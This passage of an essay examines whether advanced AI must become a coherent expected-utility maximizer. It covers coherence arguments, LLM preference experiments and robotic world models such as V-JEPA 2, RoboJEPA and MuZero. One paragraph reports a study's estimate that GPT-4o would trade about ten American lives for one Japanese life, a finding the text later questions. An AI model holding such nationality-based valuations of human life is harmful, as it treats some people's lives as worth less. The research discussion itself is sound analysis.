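The philosopher Adam Bales also rejects the argument from exploitation but thinks more nuanced arguments may be plausible. Bales suggests that formally modeling an advanced AI's decisions can matter less than finding out what sort of goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

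A weaker argument survives these objections. AI Impacts considers an agent that will exchange one red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue ones. Each time it buys a red ball for 15 blue balls and sells it for 10, it loses five blue balls. It would do better to settle on one price, such as 12. An agent will make this kind of correction only if it can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough to care, sees the loss as a reason to become consistent, and can change its preferences. AI Impacts infers that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

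In the discussion under her post, Grace distinguished agents that weakly have goals, because outcomes sometimes influence their decisions, from agents that strongly have goals and pursue them consistently. The pressure could turn the first kind into the second. Shah agreed that this argument was sensible but didn't know how strong it was. Shah had disputed the earlier step from being intelligent to having goals at all, which doesn't follow from mathematics alone.

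Yudkowsky's best reply is that training should remove any preference for circular histories, because developers usually reward AI systems for results, and a system that keeps spending resources to go round in circles scores badly. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to look coherent. However, the argument depends heavily on the scoring rule, which determines which outcomes count as the same. A developer who scores a delivery robot by parcels delivered treats being in San Francisco before the trip and being there after it as equivalent. The robot should then become coherent about parcels, but there is no guarantee that it will be coherent about anything the score leaves out.

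### Preferences between sentences

Language models offer a way to test some of this, because researchers can ask them about the same outcomes again and again. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world and asked models which of two they would prefer. The models ranged from small ones with public weights, including members of the Llama and Qwen families, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers put each question in both orders, then fitted a model in which outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The probability of choosing x over y is

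P(x over y) = N((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where N(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve is below z. If two averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

More capable language models fitted this pattern better. An agent that chose at random from each pair would have circular preferences over a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models had circular preferences over less than 1% of them. Their preferences between lotteries also came closer to expected utility, and in open-ended questions they picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

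Other experiments in 2025 found that changes in wording can alter such preferences. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values language models expressed differed greatly depending on how the same questions were presented. They also re-examined the result about lives in different countries, and found that GPT-4o usually called two options equally good when it was allowed to. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave language models moral dilemmas and reversed the wording, so that "yes" to one version meant the same as "no" to the other. Most of the models tended to answer "no" to both, so they gave opposite advice about the same situation.

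These findings are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can rank 500 sentences consistently and still rank them differently once they are reworded. The low rate of preference cycles is a real result, since random choices would have produced many more. But a model could fail this test only because the researchers had fixed the outcomes in advance and decided which differences to ignore. For example, a model that answers "A" whichever way the two options are ordered has chosen each outcome once, and the method counts this as indifference. If "x in first place" and "x in second place" were separate outcomes, the same answers would show a strict preference for first place.

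To show that a model has utilities over the world, researchers would need evidence that it treats different descriptions of the same event alike and that it acts to bring about the events it claims to prefer. Consistent answers to fixed sentences are not evidence of either. A comment on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argues that nobody knows whether a preference expressed in conversation by Claude, Anthropic's language model, refers to objects and events in its environment or only to its own inputs.

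The wording effects don't prove the opposite either. A new wording sometimes conveys new information, and then a changed answer may be reasonable. But this can't explain a tendency to answer "no" to both versions of a question. A system whose stated preferences vary with wording might also still pursue a goal steadily when given a task. For example, a robot controlled by a language model could give inconsistent answers about whether broken cups matter, yet carry every cup safely to the shelf.

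## What people and AI systems represent when they act

An agent's stated preferences reveal little about how it represents a cup when handling it. Psychologists can study this by comparing what people predict, notice and remember with the actual scene. Engineers can train a network to form its own representation of a scene, then test which details it keeps. Neither people nor machines track atoms, but they differ in which details they keep, and only some of the machines use those details to calculate an expected score.

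### Rough simulations of falling blocks

Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that people predict physical events by running something like a video game's physics engine in their heads. Such an engine treats a block as a rigid solid. Each rigid body takes 12 numbers, so ten moving blocks take 120, plus their shapes and weights.

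In the first experiment, 13 people looked at 60 haphazard towers of ten blocks, six times each, and rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a program that worked as follows:

1. Shift each block at random, typically by a fifth of its shorter side, because people can't see exact positions.
2. Add a random push about as strong as a light tap.
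3. Simulate gravity, friction and collisions, and note what share of the blocks fall.
4. Repeat with new random shifts and pushes, and average the results.

The program's averages had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. A simulation with exact positions and no push had a correlation of only 0.64. One tower stood in the exact simulation but fell in almost all the noisy ones, and people rated it among the least stable. The researchers had chosen the amounts of noise to fit these ratings, which inflates the 0.92. But they kept the same amounts when they asked ten people which way towers would fall, and people's average answer was within 45 degrees of the program's for 89% of the towers.

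The last experiment is similar to the case of someone who might knock a table while reaching for the salt. Ten people looked at tables holding red and yellow blocks, imagined a bump hard enough to knock some of them off, and judged which colour was more likely to reach the floor. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the program's when the bump could come from any side. The correlation fell to 0.68 if the program ignored the small barriers on the edges of some tables.

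Battaglia and colleagues used the variation in people's answers to estimate that each judgement relied on only about three to seven simulated runs. This is enough to predict likely events, but it can easily miss a rare but serious one. In the earlier choice between reaching across a cup and walking round the table, reaching broke the cup with probability 0.1. An agent who imagined five reaches would see no breakages in 0.9⁵, or about 59%, of cases. In those cases she would value reaching at 10 and choose it, although its expected utility was 5 and walking's was 7.5.

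### Leaving obstacles out of the plan

People also simplify a scene by ignoring parts of it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked 161 people to steer a dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Each maze had seven obstacles, and after reaching the goal people rated how aware they had been of each one. The researchers' theory is that people keep in mind the set of obstacles c with the highest value of

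U(plan made with c) − number of obstacles in c

U measures how well the plan works in the real maze, where each step subtracts 1. Including an obstacle carries a separate penalty of 1, so it produces a net gain of 3 if leaving the obstacle out would add four steps to the route, and a net loss of 1 if leaving it out would make no difference.

Seven obstacles can form 2⁷ = 128 sets. A program made a plan with each set, tried it in the full maze, and calculated how likely each obstacle was to belong to a good set. The researchers then divided the 84 obstacles twice, once by whether the program gave them a probability above one half and once by whether people's average awareness of them was above the middle of the scale. The correlation between the two divisions was 0.52.

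People may not report their own awareness accurately, so another 78 people took a memory test. Their mazes included obstacles that were far from the best route but affected which route was best. After each maze, they saw two obstacles and chose which one had been in it. The formula predicted which obstacles they would remember. To check whether planning was responsible, the researchers showed the same patterns to 88 people who had no maze to solve, and had 80 others follow a trail of crumbs along somebody else's route. What these people remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered.

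This is good evidence that people fit their coarse states to the decision, much as Horvitz and Klein's method does. In Greco's terms, people seem to be good at building small worlds. But the program made 128 plans to find the best simplification of a maze that it could have solved by planning once with all seven obstacles. Ho and colleagues don't claim that the mind works this way, and they leave open how people find good simplifications. The mazes were also easier than a kitchen in that people could see every obstacle and knew what it would do.

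### Where the shortcuts fail

In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman report nine experiments with 313 people. Participants watched a ball bounce until it vanished, imagined the rest of its path, and indicated when it would land. They were accurate with one ball but much worse with two. A model that moves one ball at a time fitted their answers better than a model that moves both together. Making the balls move in tandem helped only a little. According to Harvard's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), offering people money for correct answers didn't seem to help.

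This is hard to reconcile with people mentally simulating ten blocks tumbling at once. They may treat a tower as one object or a few groups, or they may not simulate it at all. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* suggests that general rules could work about as well as simulation, and *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* cites experiments in which people relied on quick, good-enough habits. Battaglia and colleagues tested one alternative, that people judge towers by features such as height, and found that it predicted people's ratings less well than simulation. But a noisy simulation can predict the ratings even if people don't run one.

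Memory may also add errors. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, showed 100 people two random six-block towers each, for one second per tower, and asked them to rebuild each one from memory. Of the 56 unstable towers, people rebuilt 36 to be more stable and 9 to be less stable. Another 100 people rebuilt four-block towers, and of the 32 unstable ones, 18 became more stable and 1 less stable. Someone who remembers a stack of cups as steadier than it was will underestimate the chance that it falls.

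The bias may be weaker than these ratios suggest. In the six-block experiment, people also turned 46 of the 144 stable towers into unstable ones, so fewer towers were stable after rebuilding than before. Most of the random towers were stable, so an inaccurate copy of an unstable tower is likely to be stable even without a bias.

### Encoders, predictors and planners

Many robots and game-playing programs use a learned world model to simplify what they observe. An encoder, which is a learned abstraction φ, turns images into a list of numbers z that serves as the coarse state. A predictor takes z and a possible action and calculates what z will be a moment later. A planner uses the predictor to try out many sequences of actions, scores the predicted results, and carries out the start of the best sequence.

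*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes an encoder trained at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. During training, a program hides patches of each clip, and a predictor estimates the numbers that the encoder would produce for those patches, rather than their pixels. The encoder can therefore drop unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree, and keep the path of a moving object.

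With this method, an encoder that produced the same numbers for every video would make prediction perfect but useless. To prevent this, the researchers calculated the targets with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, which training can't directly adjust to make prediction easier. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video. Using this predictor, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects, although none of the training data came from those robots.

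Other developers train video world models, which generate the pixels of future frames. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) says that the main types of video generator are designed primarily for photorealism, while models like V-JEPA are designed to learn useful internal features. A person can spot mistakes by watching a generated video, but the computer has to generate every visual detail, such as each leaf on a tree. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that planning each action takes about 16 seconds with the robot version of V-JEPA 2 and about four minutes with a comparable method that generates pixels.

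Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, extended the approach to a predictor with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. The user gives the robot one photograph of the finished task, which the encoder turns into z_goal. The planner looks for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise

distance(z_H, z_goal)

where z_H is the predicted state after H steps. It starts with random sequences of actions, keeps those that end nearest the goal, generates new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. After the robot moves, it looks again and makes a new plan.

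At the lower of its two resolutions, RoboJEPA's encoder turns one camera image into a grid of 15 × 20 patches with 1,664 numbers each. This coarse state has about 500,000 numbers, more than twice as many as the image has colour values. It is coarse because the encoder leaves out detail. Even so, it is about 10²⁰ times shorter than a list of the positions and velocities of a cup's atoms.

### Predicting only what affects value

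RoboJEPA's predictor has to reproduce the encoder's description of the whole scene, whether or not the details matter to the task. In 2019 Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind had shown with MuZero that a model can do without most of this. MuZero learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without a description of the rules, and played the three board games at least as well as AlphaZero, whose designers had supplied them. It has three learned functions:

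- The first turns what is on the board or screen into a hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a move, and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward.
- The third estimates, from a hidden state, which moves are promising and how much total reward to expect.

MuZero chooses a move by searching through imagined games for the one with the highest estimated total reward. It is trained to predict only rewards, moves and total reward, so its hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board.

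Christopher Grimm and colleagues named the underlying principle "value equivalence" in 2020. Roughly, two models are value-equivalent if they agree on

r(s, a) + γ·Σ P(s′|s, a)·V(s′)

for every state and action, and for every value function V that the agent needs. As before, r is the immediate reward and γ discounts later ones. A model that wrongly predicts that wiping a blue cup turns it red is value-equivalent to a correct one if colour never affects V.

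A value-equivalent model can even misrepresent which outcomes are possible. For example, reaching across the cup can leave it intact or broken, with an expected utility of 5. A model in which reaching always leads to one imaginary state worth 5 gives the same expected utility. DeepMind researchers later added explicit chance events to MuZero because a single average state is inadequate when an agent should respond differently to each outcome.

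RoboJEPA's training, by contrast, penalises the absolute difference between each predicted number and the true one, so the prediction with the lowest average penalty is the median. If the cup survives nine reaches in ten and the images don't show which reach will break it, the median outcome is an intact cup. A perfectly trained model would therefore predict an intact cup every time, and the planner would give no weight to the risk of breaking it. The robot can correct a slip by looking again after each movement, but it can't repair a broken cup. *From Generation to Simulation* mentions a version of the method that predicts probabilities, but its developers have tested it only in theory and in toy experiments.

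On the other hand, RoboJEPA can accept new goals more easily. If engineers trained a MuZero-style robot only to keep cups intact, and then asked it to fetch the blue one, its hidden states might contain no information about colour. To give RoboJEPA the same goal, they would only need a photograph of the blue cup in the right place.

### Models with a separate entry for each object

RoboJEPA and MuZero have no part of their state designed to represent the cup, but object-centric models do. *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2024) describes each state as a list of items and their attributes, such as "potion, in inventory". Each action is an attempt to change one attribute of one item, and the model estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed.

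The planner then explicitly maximises an expected score. The goal is worth 1 and everything else 0, so the expected score is the probability of reaching the goal. Suppose an agent can open a door with a key or by kicking it. Picking up the key and turning it each succeed with probability 0.9, and the kick succeeds with probability 0.7. The key opens the door with probability 0.9·0.9 = 0.81, so the agent uses the key.

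The method learned faster than competing methods in two-dimensional crafting games and in MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles. But the model assumes that a failed action changes nothing, which is false when a robot fumbles a cup. Making a new plan after each unexpected result handles this problem in the games, where mistakes usually have minor consequences. The researchers also supplied the list of objects, or trained a network to recognise them from labelled examples, and left for future work the problem of getting an agent to discover objects unaided.

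A robot also needs geometry, which a list of attributes can omit. The planner in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Relational Transition Models for Bilevel Planning* (Chitnis, Silver and colleagues, 2021) therefore keeps both symbols, such as On(cup, table), and measurements of each object's position and size. Like other task and motion planners, it plans over the symbols first, but it uses learned models of the measurements to find the movements. It stops at the first plan it predicts will reach the goal, which is closer to Simon's satisficing than to maximising expected utility.

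### Tests of physical understanding

Developmental psychologists show babies two nearly identical scenes, one of them physically impossible, and measure how long the babies look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave a similar test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They measured its "surprise" as the distance between the numbers it predicted for the next frames and the numbers its encoder produced from the actual frames. If a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out, this distance should be larger than if the ball reappears.

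On the IntPhys test, V-JEPA's surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 66% and 62% on two other tests. A model that predicts pixels and two language models that accept video did little better than untrained networks. V-JEPA did well when tested on whether hidden objects persist and whether objects need support. But the researchers found no significant improvement over untrained networks for collisions, or for whether solid objects can pass through each other. These are serious gaps if a model has to predict what happens when a cup hits the floor.

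Later results were mixed. In *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), a large version of V-JEPA 2 scored 97% on IntPhys, but a larger one scored 89%. *IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced harder scenes. People scored almost perfectly on them, while most of the models tested scored at chance. V-JEPA's 98% therefore partly reflects how simple the original scenes were.

The order in which RoboJEPA's abilities appeared also suggests that contact between objects is hard to learn. In simulated kitchens, models could move the robot's gripper to a chosen position after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, and do so while holding an object after about 3×10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took between 10²¹ and 10²². Pushing an object towards a target took about 10²², a hundred times as much as moving the gripper, whatever the size of the model. Zholus and colleagues also found that, with their current data and training,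 more computation would reduce the prediction error only slightly, though training on longer imagined sequences lowered the limit that the error approaches.

A network can predict motion accurately without representing the underlying physical law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits in simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little more to output the force on a planet. A network that already represented Newtonian mechanics should have needed few examples to learn this, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers also used a program to find a formula that fit the network's force predictions. The formula looked nothing like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

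An undisturbed planet repeats an orbit that is close to an ellipse, so we can predict its position without knowing any forces. The ellipse is a good coarse description if we only want to know where to point a telescope. It fails when something new happens, such as another star passing close by, because the change in the orbit depends on the force. Similarly, a robot trained on videos of only empty cups might predict their movements well without representing weight, and then spill the first full cup it picks up.

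### Robots at work

Zholus and colleagues tested RoboJEPA on a real robot arm alongside π₀.₅, a vision-language-action model. Such models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, and developers train them mostly to copy human operators. The largest RoboJEPA grasped an object in 67% of attempts, lifted one in 50%, and picked one up and placed it elsewhere in 27%. The corresponding rates for π₀.₅ were 5%, 0% and 53%. The comparison is loose because the two models were trained differently and RoboJEPA received its tasks as photographs, while π₀.₅ received them as text. The researchers suspect π₀.₅ failed at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in its robot training data.

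The systems described so far choose their actions in different ways:

| System | What its networks output | How it chooses an action | Does it maximise an explicit expected score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Rewards, promising moves and expected totals | Searches for the highest expected total reward | Yes |
| Object-centric agent of GX-Chen and colleagues | The chance of changing an object's attribute | Searches for the plan most likely to reach the goal | Yes, with utilities of 1 and 0 |
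| RoboJEPA | The encoder's numbers for future images | Searches for the actions that end nearest a goal image | It has a score, but no probabilities |
| Planner of Chitnis and colleagues | Movements and the objects' resulting positions | Takes the first plan that reaches the goal | No |
| π₀.₅ | Movements | Outputs them directly | No |

### Skill without an expected-utility calculation

These robots work without a list of atoms, and RoboJEPA and π₀.₅ also work without a hand-written symbol for a cup. Their successes show that a machine can learn coarse representations that are good enough for handling real objects, at least some of the time and in short tasks. This is strong evidence against the idea that no coarse state is adequate for objects and motion. Learning such representations is also an alternative to deriving symbols from a robot's skills.

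A robot's movements don't show that it calculates expected utilities, because very different processes can produce the same movement. A person might put a cup down slowly because she has weighed the small chance of breaking it against the time saved by hurrying. A robot trained to copy her will also put it down slowly, without representing either the chance or the time saved. An observer could say that the robot maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to an intact cup and 0 to a broken one, but those two values don't specify how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a breakage.

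Developers often use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a network to raise its average reward. Training is therefore an attempt to maximise an expected score, but the trained network may only map images to movements, without calculating their value. In situations like those in training, its movements may be close to the ones with the highest expected score. The network doesn't need to contain the score to do this, and it may respond badly if the scoring changes.

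An explicit score doesn't guarantee skill either. RoboJEPA compares hundreds of imagined futures, yet it did worse than π₀.₅ at picking and placing. MuZero shows that maximising an expected score over learned coarse states can work extremely well in games, where the rules define the score and losing does no harm. In a kitchen, somebody has to decide how bad it is to break a cup before a planner can take that into account. A photograph of the finished table doesn't include that information, and it may not show the broken pieces.
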